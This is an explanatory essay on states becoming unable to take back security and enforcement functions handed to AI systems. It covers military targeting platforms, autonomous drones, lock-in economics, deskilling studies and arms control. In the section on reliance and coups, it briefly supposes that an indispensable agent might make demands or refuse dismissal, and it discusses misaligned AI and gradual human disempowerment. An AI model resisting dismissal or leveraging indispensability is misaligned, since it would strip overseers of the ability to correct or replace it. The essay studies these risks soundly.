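# When states cannot take back security and enforcement functions given to AI systems

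## What is handed over, and what makes it hard to take back

Irreversible delegation of security to AI occurs when a state or organisation gives defence, guarding, policing or the enforcement of rules to AI systems and can no longer take that work back without unacceptable losses. Rulers faced a similar problem long before computers, when they sometimes found that they could not dismiss the foreign guards and mercenary armies they had hired. The problem is now a practical one for governments because armed forces and police agencies use AI to pick out targets, steer weapons and sort travellers, and some of them are reorganising themselves around it.

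Delegation means giving a task to someone else while keeping formal authority over it, as when the owner of a car park pays a firm to look after it at night. Economists and political scientists call the owner the principal and the firm the agent. When the firm's staff watch for thieves and chase them off, they perform a security function, which is the use or direction of force and intelligence against threats. For a state, this covers defence, guarding and the choice of military targets. When the staff fine a driver who has overstayed, they perform an enforcement function, which means detecting a breach of the rules and imposing a consequence. For a state, this includes policing, border checks and the control of welfare payments.

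A state that uses AI usually relies on two agents, a company and the system that the company supplies and maintains to carry out surveillance or issue fines. The state may be able to dismiss the company and still need a similar system.

### From advice to action

At the lowest level of delegation, AI only advises. For example, software marks a vehicle in a satellite image as a probable rocket launcher, and an officer decides what to do. At the next level, the system acts unless a human objects. An air-defence battery might announce that it will fire in ten seconds, then fire if nobody cancels. At the highest level, the system acts alone, either because nobody is asked or because nobody could answer, as with a drone that carries no radio. An AI-operated system is one in which AI makes or carries out the decisions in normal operation, whether or not a human may formally override it. This definition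 includes the battery and the drone but, at least formally, excludes the image software.

In practice, the boundaries between these steps are unclear. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The volume of recommendations can also move a system beyond advising without any change to its software. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* relays a US official's statement that one American targeting platform can produce 1,000 recommendations an hour, and a report that about 20 people using it match the output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to judge 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. Nothing in the report shows that any unit works at that pace, but an officer who did would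 be approving by default, and the system would have moved up a step without any change to the rules.

### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

That platform is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports and marks possible targets. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in March, so the two counts probably measure different things. The Pentagon's AI chief credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the same official as saying that Maven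 has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems the military used to analyse data.

All of this is in use, and formally it is all advisory. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. The admiral who led the Iran campaign promised that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* The same article describes Israeli systems that propose targets in Gaza, where analysts reportedly went from about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. The assurances of human control come from the people who run or sell the systems, and outsiders can do little to check how much thought goes into each approval.

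Intelligence reporting may have been handed over further than targeting. The Tom's Hardware article, as reposted by SoylentNews, reports that the head of the US agency for satellite intelligence said in March that Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, with no human involvement, by June. This was an announced plan, not a report that it had happened. The article also notes that Congress has declared the authorization of targeting and launches "inherently governmental". This limits what the Pentagon may lawfully hand over, but the limit does not cover the preparation of those decisions.

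Drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine cover the whole range of autonomy, but the most common form is modest. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes "target lock", in which the operator marks a target on the screen and the software keeps the drone on course for the last seconds if Russian jamming cuts the link. РБК-Украина's *Год до войны без людей?* reports that most Ukrainian combat systems still leave the decision to fire with a commander or operator. In *Lethal algorithms*, McAuliffe estimates that drones with AI guidance make up a small percentage of the millions both sides have launched, but warns that reliable numbers do not exist.

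The Russian V2U is the clearest candidate for a weapon that acts alone. McAuliffe reports that Ukrainian analysts who took apart recovered examples found an Nvidia computer running decision-making software, and that variants from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication. The lack of this hardware is good evidence that nobody could call the drone back after launch, but weaker evidence that the software chose freely among targets, since a drone can also fly without communication to a point programmed beforehand. McAuliffe raises the same doubt about reported Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut. Ukraine has also claimed a self-targeting drone, used in Crimea but not mass-produced. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects drones to still have human operators in the medium term, because an error on a 200-kilometre flight could turn the drone against friendly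 troops or civilians.

American rules on cyber defence and policing are more cautious. Antivirus programs have quarantined files without human approval for years. But according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the Pentagon's new instruction on software treats AI output as unverified input and requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to security-critical functions. The instruction governs how code is written and does not settle what AI may do on its own during an attack.

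The US Department of Homeland Security, which runs border and immigration enforcement, forbids its staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or the denial of benefits. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer may now waive this rule in individual cases, provided the exception complies with the law and government-wide policy and the officer documents the reasons.

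Plans go much further than this and are easily mistaken for facts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants an Autonomous Warfare Command with its own powers to buy and deploy autonomous systems. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026), the command's target date is 1 October 2027, and the roughly $50 billion he seeks for such systems depends on a funding bill that Congress had not approved as of October 2026. The command was still taking shape in December, and Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes guidance with deadlines for setting it up. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) lists a further request of $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance programme. However, the newsletter Banner and Backbone places nearly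 $54 billion for autonomous warfare inside the unapproved bill, so the two sums may overlap and should not be added together. It also quotes an analyst who thinks the Congress elected in November could cut Drone Dominance to a "fraction" of the request.

The Army's plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years is more concrete, with the first tens of thousands due in 2026. But pilots wearing headsets fly most small drones, so the purchase is little evidence of how much decision-making the Army will hand over to software.

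### What "irreversible" means

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Withdrawing from an arrangement costs money, and in security it also creates danger, because an enemy or a smuggler can exploit the gap between removing a system and having a substitute that works as well. A delegation is irreversible to the extent that the expense and danger exceed what the principal can bear. That limit depends on circumstances, as does the time available. An army that could retrain its targeting staff over five years of peace may be unable to do so in the second week of a war. Anyone who calls a delegation irreversible should therefore be able to say how long withdrawal would take and how much expense and danger it would involve, since otherwise the claim cannot be tested. Withdrawal tends to become slower, more expensive and more dangerous the longer a system is used, as switching costs mount and people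 lose the skills they no longer practise.

A state can have the legal right to withdraw a function from an AI system without the practical ability to do so. The Homeland Security directive lets the department's AI chief order the retirement of uses that break the rules, but this authority does not provide staff to take over the work when a use ends.

Britain's National Health Service is a civilian example. It has a £330 million contract with Palantir for a data platform, with a break clause that the government could use in 2027. According to Banner and Backbone, which relays reports by the Guardian and the Financial Times, a review concluded that using the clause would be too disruptive, and ministers will extend the contract. But 29 of the hospital trusts that the health service lists as benefiting from the platform said that it was not live or that they did not use its applications, and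 unused software ought to be easy to drop. (The health service says that nearly 140 trusts have reported benefits.) Ministers also plan to buy a British alternative, which might replace Palantir in two years. The arrangement therefore looks close to irreversible in 2027 but fairly reversible two years later.

In supplier withdrawal, the provider, or the government that controls it, cuts off or limits a system against the user's wishes. The Hornet attack drone, which El HuffPost describes among the systems with target lock, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, so the satellite company could in principle break that link regardless of what the army using the drone wanted. Terms of use can also restrict a system. A dispute over such limits preceded the Pentagon's decision to treat Anthropic, whose Claude model Maven used, as a supply chain risk.

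Whether a state can stop using an AI system is independent of whether the supplier can withdraw it. A state that owns its software, runs it on its own machines and has dismissed all its human officers is safe from supplier withdrawal but cannot go back to using human officers. A state that rents a system by the month can lose it overnight, but can cope if it has kept its officers in training. A state is in the worst position when it cannot stop using the system but its supplier can withdraw it, because the supplier can then raise the price or attach conditions and the state has nothing to threaten in return.

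### Three things a user might take back

"Taking back" a function can mean removing the supplier, removing the AI, or giving up the function altogether. A hypothetical border service illustrates how different these can be.

Suppose a country has 60 million border crossings a year. Ten years ago it bought an AI system that reads each traveller's documents, compares them with travel and police records, and either opens the gate or sends the traveller to an interview. The border service used to employ thousands of officers at the gates and now employs 500, who conduct the interviews.

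If the government falls out with the company, it can turn to supplier replacement, which swaps one AI system for another and leaves the function with AI. This is inconvenient but manageable. The government invites bids, runs the new system beside the old one for a few months, and moves the gates over one airport at a time. Above all, it needs the right to its own data and enough documentation for a new supplier to connect to the equipment. Governments can secure both in advance. For instance, ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that the Pentagon's software instruction requires contracts to provide sufficient intellectual property and data rights for long-term operation and modification.

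Now suppose a court rules that no machine may decide who enters the country, and the government must return the function to people. If an officer needs ten minutes to process each file by hand, 60 million crossings a year take 10 million hours of work. At 1,500 working hours per officer, that is about 6,700 officers. The service has 500, all of them busy with interviews. If its academy can train 400 a year and nobody retires, filling the posts takes nearly 17 years. Even an excellent contract with strong data rights would not shorten that time, which would span several governments.

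A state can shorten the wait by accepting a lower standard. Ten years ago, officers looked at a passport and a face and waved most people through, rather than spending ten minutes on each file. At one minute per traveller, the country needs about 670 officers and could train them in under two years. Part of what looks like dependence on AI is therefore an unwillingness to give up a standard of checking that only AI made practical. Similarly, if 20 people in a targeting cell use AI to do the work of 2,000, the army can return to human analysts soon if it accepts far fewer targets. That may be acceptable in peacetime, but an army facing an enemy that keeps its own AI may find that it cannot accept the lower standard, and so cannot shorten the wait this way.

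The country could also stop performing the function. Most members of the European Union have stopped routine passport checks at their common borders. Stopping requires no new supplier or officers, but the country loses whatever the function provided. This option suits parking fines far better than air defence, which no state can sensibly give up just to end its dependence on the system that provides it.

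Whether the state can withdraw therefore depends on what it would be withdrawing from. It may be able to drop the supplier but not to do without the AI, so a minister who says it can withdraw and a critic who says it cannot may both be right.

### Reliance, coups and runaway systems

Most reliance is harmless. A hospital relies on the electricity grid, but it has a backup generator and staff who know how to start it. Fallback capacity is the people, skills and equipment kept ready to perform a function without the usual system, and it separates reliance from irreversible delegation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws a similar line for a whole civilisation. It argues that delegation alone does not permanently disempower humanity, since people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacement, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The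 danger begins when those no longer offer a realistic way back. The paper is a conceptual analysis without measurements, so it helps identify what to look for but not how often it occurs.

Irreversible delegation differs from a coup, in which somebody seizes authority that the law gives to others. It can happen without a seizure or bad intent. Parliament approves the money, the ministry signs the contract, and each step is lawful. At the end the same people hold the same offices, but they have lost the option of taking back the functions they delegated. Delegation can still create the conditions for a coup, because an agent that knows it is indispensable may begin to make demands or refuse dismissal.

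Loss of control over an AI system is a different problem, in which the system does something that its principal did not order or has forbidden. A drone that attacks friendly troops after a navigation error is out of control, but the army can scrap that model the next day and fight on with others. The AI border gates in the example do exactly what the government tells them to do, but the government cannot give them up. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish misaligned AI that acts strategically from a gradual disempowerment that comes from accumulated dependence, without any one decisive incident. A single system can have both problems, which is worse than having either alone, because a state that discovers a serious fault in a system it cannot do without must either tolerate the fault or go without the functions the system performs. But evidence of one problem is not evidence of the other,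 so a system's record of perfect obedience does not show whether a state could manage without it.

### The state that never wants to withdraw

A harder case is a state that could take back the function but never wants to. Its AI border gates work well, travellers like them, and no party proposes bringing the officers back. After thirty years, it looks the same from outside as a neighbour that has the same gates but cannot remove them.

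The contented state has not delegated irreversibly under the definition above, which concerns what a principal can do rather than what it chooses to do. That seems right, since a town that always votes to keep its fire brigade still has the power to close it. The test is whether a government that changed its mind, or a newly elected one that thought differently, could take the function back within a stated time and at a cost it could bear.

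A government that is content with an AI system tends not to test whether it could take the work back. Its plans for returning to human checks may date from a time when the ministry still had officers to carry them out, and it would learn this only by trying. What a state "can bear" also depends partly on what it is willing to bear. When British ministers found it too disruptive to leave Palantir, they may have been judging the effect on hospitals or preferring to avoid political trouble, and the published reasons do not settle which. Finally, a government may be content because of the system's own reports of threats caught and errors avoided, with no independent officers left who could contradict them, in which case its satisfaction results partly from its dependence.

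A state that is content with the arrangement may still be able to reverse it, but its own word is poor evidence that it can. A ministry that says it could go back whenever it liked can show this by running one airport without the automated gates for a month, using only the officers it already has.

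## How dependence grows over time

In its first year, the hypothetical border service could have switched off its new gates over a weekend and sent the officers back to their desks. Ten years later, it would need 17 years to return to human operation at the same standard, although nobody decided to give up that option. Economists call this lock-in, which means that leaving an arrangement costs more than staying, even if another arrangement would have been better from the start. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as a strict form of path dependence, the tendency of past choices to narrow later ones. It identifies expensive, long-lived assets as one source of inertia. For a security service, these assets are often the smaller part of the problem, because other users, suppliers, politics and lost skills also make withdrawal harder each year.

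### Why the next unit buys the same system

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled buyers who arrive one after another and choose between two technologies. The buyers have different tastes, but each gets more out of a technology the more people already use it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. If chance gives one technology an early lead, the lead eventually outweighs taste, and every later buyer chooses that technology.

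Suppose police forces choose between two systems for matching faces and vehicles. Each force values the system that suits it at 10 and the other at 8, and every other force on a system adds 0.1 to its value, because the forces can search each other's records. Once system A has 21 more users than system B, a force better suited to B still does better with A, even if the early users who gave A its lead chose badly.

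The Pentagon's Maven system probably has increasing returns. An officer who joins a headquarters where everyone plans on Maven gains little from using a better program alone. Maven also replaces older systems, which leaves fewer to go back to. Its number of users roughly doubled between January and September 2026, but that does not prove increasing returns, since an order from above would produce the same growth.

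A state can become dependent even on the best AI system on the market. Economists disagree about how often buyers get stuck with an inferior technology. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) argues that in the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, the evidence for a better rival layout was weak. This objection does little to show that a state could stop using a system it depends on, since that system may not be inferior.

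### What the supplier gains

Changing supplier means retraining staff, converting records and testing the new system. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the economics of such switching costs, describes a pattern in which a supplier offers a bargain to win a customer and raises the price once leaving would be expensive. If a rival would run a police force's cameras for £10 million a year, and moving to the rival costs £6 million, the present supplier can charge almost £12 million a year on a three-year renewal and still cost the force less than switching. A ministry that compares the opening price of an AI system with the salaries of its officers may therefore underestimate what the system will cost.

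In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), Oliver Williamson examined investments that are useful only with one partner. A ministry may have ten bidders before it signs a contract but only one realistic partner five years later, because it has since adapted to the winner. Suppose an air force spends £100 million on ground stations, data links and crew training for one company's drones, and could reuse only £20 million of this with another company's. The first company can then demand better terms worth up to £80 million before the air force would prefer to switch.

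The state can also hold the bargaining power, as when a company builds a factory for a single army's design. Software suppliers usually depend less on one buyer, since they can sell much of the same code to other governments. Williamson expected partners to foresee the problem and protect themselves through long contracts, guarantees or mergers. A state has stronger powers than a private customer because it can pass a law or take over a company, but these powers are of little use if the company and its computers are abroad.

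### Who would lose from withdrawal

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied Arthur's idea to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He argued that politics is even more prone to lock-in than markets. A firm with a bad arrangement may lose customers to a competitor, but a ministry usually has no competitor. Politicians also tend to give less weight to what will happen after they leave office, and people who have adapted to an arrangement have reasons to defend it.

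The planned Autonomous Warfare Command shows how a group opposed to withdrawing AI systems could form. In October 2026 the command had only a target date and a funding request, and cancelling it would have disappointed relatively few people. If it opens as planned, some officers will depend on autonomous systems for promotion, companies will have contracts, and members of Congress will have factories in their districts. All of them could sincerely oppose withdrawal, because they would know the systems best and would have seen them work.

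As AI systems take over more of the work, fewer human staff remain who could oppose their role. Thousands of border officers can form a union and vote together, but 500 interviewers have much less influence. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* argues more broadly that replacing human labour with AI can weaken both deliberate controls, such as voting, and the influence people have simply because institutions need them to function.

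Political resistance can also slow delegation. Pilots and police unions predate AI suppliers and have reasons to oppose systems that would replace pilots and police officers. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) states as an assumption that the economic and strategic benefits of advanced AI will grow until restricting its use becomes undesirable or too difficult. How quickly a system's supporters outnumber its opponents will probably differ between countries and services.

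### Skills that nobody practises

Skill loss differs from the other mechanisms because money cannot quickly reverse it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they can, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator then acts only in the hardest moments, without the daily practice that used to prepare people for them.

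The first operators of an automated system cope because they once did the whole job by hand. Bainbridge warned that automated systems were "riding on their skills", and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies the warning to computer security. Junior analysts learn the trade by scanning for vulnerabilities, sorting alerts and reading logs. If AI does all of this, they don't get the experience they need to become senior analysts. A security service might not notice the loss for a decade, until its older staff retire.

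Designers can also leave out the controls a person would need to take over. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that autonomous vehicles may have no steering wheel and that AI-run industrial controls may have no human interface. A navy that buys patrol boats without a bridge cannot crew them later, however well trained its sailors are.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models skill loss mathematically. In the model, people lose a skill gradually as AI improves, until the AI reaches a critical capability and the skill collapses. Removing the AI does not restore the skill along the same path. The model also implies that a perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run, because they never need to practise. According to the paper, evidence supports the rates of decay it uses, but not the threshold or the two stable states it predicts. The model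 is therefore a hypothesis about how a police force might lose the ability to work without AI, and nobody has yet observed such a collapse.

### What happened to doctors

The most direct measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality.

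Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Doctors then used the tool in some examinations and not in others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the tool arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

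This is a large fall for such experienced doctors, but the study was observational. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The study also does not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can affect how much they find. The later group contained more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but was slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. The researchers adjusted for sex and age and still found a fall, though other differences between the groups may remain. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors do not seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*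 (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

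| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did better with AI, and neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before having it. Six doctors got worse between the first and last phases, five got better and two stayed about the same. The trial could have missed a modest effect, particularly because three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. These doctors were also gaining ordinary experience over nearly two years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

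Both results may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish effect may therefore be temporary. That would also explain how doctors with decades of practice could get worse within three months, since attention can change faster than knowledge. Another study found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when a detection tool was on.

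Evidence from other kinds of work is just as mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, bases its account of lost skill on the Polish study and treats that result as a signal that needs confirmation. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) warns that performing worse without AI does not prove that a person has lost a skill, since anyone does long division more slowly without a calculator. It reports one experiment in which students with unrestricted AI help later did worse in mathematics without it, although that result is sensitive to the statistical method. In another study, people who practised writing with AI later wrote better on their own.

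A more worrying example for security services comes from medicine, where trainees who had received advice from a biased AI repeated its systematic error in later decisions made without it. If the same happens to intelligence analysts, they could keep making some of a faulty system's errors after their agency removes it.

### What happened to pilots

Airlines have faced this problem for longer. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. The automatic system handed control to the crew after faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled. French investigators listed the crew's lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes. The accident shows how dangerous a sudden handover can be, but it is weaker evidence that pilots forget skills they once had, because this crew had not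 been trained in the skill they needed.

Casner, Geven and colleagues tested pilots' skills more directly in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. The sample was small, and the study compared tasks rather than following the same pilots over several years.

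Aviation regulators have acted without waiting for better evidence. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US aviation regulator has repeatedly told operators to keep up manual flying skills. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, has also warned that continuous use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft.

### Soldiers, analysts and police

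Image analysts are the closest match to the doctors in the colonoscopy studies. Both search pictures for something that is usually absent, and both may come to look mainly where the software draws a box. But doctors learn from a laboratory whether a growth they removed was an adenoma, while analysts may never learn whether an object in a satellite image was a rocket launcher. An agency might therefore take much longer to notice that its analysts were getting worse than a hospital would with its doctors.

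The study of airline pilots applies better to soldiers. If drone operators are like airline pilots, they may still be able to fly by hand after years of automation, but struggle to keep track of where they are and what to do next once jamming blocks the navigation signal. An army that tests only whether its operators can fly by hand could then overestimate how well they would fight without AI.

These studies' findings apply least to police work. Checking a passport resembles other visual searches, but questioning a frightened traveller or knowing which families on a street are feuding does not. None of the studies measured such skills, so any estimate of how fast officers would lose them would be a guess.

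The studies also don't cover the larger loss, which is the loss of the workforce itself. All the doctors and pilots were still employed, and the Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without the tool after it arrived. A border service that closes its academy may have no officers left to retrain. Even if the Norwegian result holds everywhere and individuals recover their skills quickly, this would not help a service that has stopped hiring officers.

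### A test for leaving

These mechanisms raise two different costs. A state pays some costs once, such as buying equipment and breaking contracts. Others continue through the transition gap, the time between removing a system and having a substitute that works as well. A simple test compares both with the harm of staying:

D/r > S + L × T

D is the yearly harm of keeping the system, minus any advantage the AI has over its replacement. The discount rate, r, is how much less a government cares about harm next year than harm today. D/r is the present value of that yearly harm if it continues forever. S is the one-off cost of leaving, L is the yearly loss during the transition gap, and T is the length of the gap in years. The state should leave if the left side is larger.

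Suppose that a hypothetical state's AI policing system does £3 billion of harm a year, through wrongful arrests and the supplier's rising prices. At a discount rate of 5%, the present value of that harm, if it continues indefinitely, is 3/0.05 = £60 billion. Early on, leaving the system has a one-off cost of £20 billion, and the police force loses £10 billion a year until it has a replacement, which takes one year. Leaving therefore costs 20 + 10 × 1 = £30 billion, which is less than the harm from staying, so the state should leave.

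After ten more years, skilled officers have retired and the academy has closed. The one-off cost is now 30 and the transition gap is six years. Leaving costs 30 + 10 × 6 = 90, while the harm of staying is still 60. The state is now locked in, because it should stay even though it would have been better off leaving at the beginning.

The cost of leaving rose by 60, of which 50 came from the longer gap and 10 from the higher one-off cost. A state with these numbers would gain more from keeping its academy open than from negotiating a cheap exit from the contract. If both costs rise evenly over the ten years, leaving stops being worthwhile after five years, and no particular event at that point would alert a minister.

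The result also depends on how much weight a government gives the future. At a discount rate of 3%, the total harm of staying is 100, and leaving is right even after ten years. A government that looks only at the four years until the next election counts a harm of 12, and would not leave even when the burden of leaving is 30. This illustrates Pierson's point about politicians' short horizons, and it shows that a government can miss the time when leaving is easiest even if its calculations are correct.

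The test discounts the harm of staying but not the losses during the gap. Discounting these too would lower the later loss from leaving to about 82, which is still more than 60. A more serious flaw is that the formula adds up losses as if the state were certain to survive them. A country invaded in the second year of the gap would not receive the savings counted for the tenth. For air defence, a state should therefore also ask whether it could survive the worst year. An organisation that may lawfully stop a system but has no workable alternative, a case that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, has a very large T in the formula.

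### When a rival keeps its AI

The yearly loss during the gap also depends on what other states do. An army that returns to human analysts loses less if its enemy does the same.

Two hypothetical rivals, North and South, both use AI to direct their forces. Both worry about accidents and their suppliers, and both would prefer that neither used AI this way. The numbers below, also illustrative, show how good each outcome is for each side, with North's first.

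| | South keeps AI | South withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps AI | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| North withdraws | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If South keeps its AI, North gets 2 by keeping its own and 0 by withdrawing it. If South withdraws its AI, North gets 4 by keeping its own and 3 by withdrawing it. North therefore does better by keeping its AI whatever South does, and the same is true for South. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states keep their AI and get 2 each when they would get 3 each if both withdrew.

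An agreement to withdraw together can make leaving worthwhile for a state that would be locked in if it acted alone. In the policing example, the total loss from leaving late was 30 + 10 × 6 = 90. If an army faced the same losses, and a rival's simultaneous withdrawal cut its yearly loss from 10 to 4, the total would be 30 + 4 × 6 = 54, which is below the threshold of 60 for leaving to be worthwhile. The army would need no domestic preparation to get this reduction, but it would have to believe that its rival had really withdrawn.

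*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes competition as self-reinforcing. Organisations that refuse to let AI guide decisions fall behind those that allow it. Once AI sets the pace of work, people can keep up only by using more AI. Each decision to do so saves time or money, but people eventually lose the skills they would need to take over again, and stopping the systems becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. The paper applies the same reasoning to armed forces and concludes that taking AI out of a military would endanger the nation because rivals would outmatch its forces.

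The account explains well why sensible officials might make themselves dependent. However, this part of the paper is an argument, with no data on how much faster dependent organisations become or on any that tried to reverse their dependence. It also relies on an assumption about how much automation helps.

### How large is the advantage?

Competition locks states in only if the advantage of AI is large enough. In the game, joint withdrawal is worth 3, and a state that keeps its AI while the other withdraws gets 4. If it got 2.5 instead, it would no longer gain by cheating, and both states could withdraw safely if each trusted the other to do so. If a state that withdrew alone also got more than 2, it should withdraw without waiting for the other.

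Hendrycks and colleagues say advanced AI could give one state a "superweapon", such as a cyberweapon that destroys a rival's infrastructure or a means of finding its nuclear submarines. No state has such a weapon. They also make a weaker claim, that a force without AI would lose to one that has it. This would be enough for lock-in, because no general would want to give up AI and command the force that would lose.

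The war in Ukraine provides little evidence about how a side with AI would fare against a side without it, because both sides use AI guidance and drones with it seem to be a small share of the total. The American campaign against Iran is not a clean test either. The AI system Maven may have helped the United States strike thousands of targets, but the number of targets measures activity rather than results, and the United States also had far more aircraft and better intelligence.

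The advantage of using AI systems is likely to vary with the function. If missiles arrive within seconds, a human crew may be too slow whatever its training, and a state that gave up automated air defence while its rivals kept theirs would take a grave risk. A procurement office or a team that writes monthly intelligence assessments does not have to act within seconds. Competition could therefore keep a state from withdrawing AI systems from a few functions but leave it free to withdraw them from many others, even if its ministry describes them all as essential to national security.

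Dependence on AI also creates military risks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* argues that lost human skills and missing manual controls could make systems more vulnerable to attack and slower to recover. It adds that one biased system used everywhere can spread the same error, whereas many separate people would have made different ones. The deterrence plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that states can sabotage a rival's AI projects fairly easily, by cyberattack or by striking data centres. A force that relied on the same data centres would be exposed to the same attacks, though drones that carry their own computers would be less exposed.

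### States that gave up weapons together

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states could agree to halt AI development. They argue that militaries want the very capabilities that make AI dangerous, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective because each side would suspect the other of secret work. The history of arms control partly supports their argument.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which were modern weapons that both armies valued. They had destroyed nearly 2,700 by 1991, and each side sent inspectors to watch the other. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, and the largest navies scrapped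 ships they had already built. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the agreement.

Agreements have done worse when compliance is hard to check. The convention banning biological weapons took effect in 1975 without inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it with an enormous weapons programme. The chemical weapons convention has inspectors, who confirmed in 2023 that states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stocks.

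These cases show that rivals can escape the prisoner's dilemma, sometimes for decades, so withdrawal is possible despite competition. But those agreements had advantages that an agreement on AI would lack. Inspectors can count missiles and measure battleships, but software looks the same from outside whether it recommends a target or selects one, and an army that removed it could restore it from a copy within hours. The two superpowers also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither had to choose between the treaty and its security. An agreement would therefore be most plausible for a narrow and visible use of AI, such as drones with no radio, because inspectors could check whether the radio is missing. A promise to remove all AI from armed forces would be very difficult to check.

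### A forecast of lock-in

Kim, Lee and colleagues bring several of these mechanisms together in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They define AI lock-in as excessive reliance that makes people lose skills, reduces their ability to function independently and leaves society vulnerable if AI becomes unavailable or compromised. They say it is already emerging among individuals, in societies and at the national level, and that a service outage or a geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. They want AI safety researchers to treat lock-in as a separate problem, alongside alignment (making AI do what people intend) and AI's effects on society.

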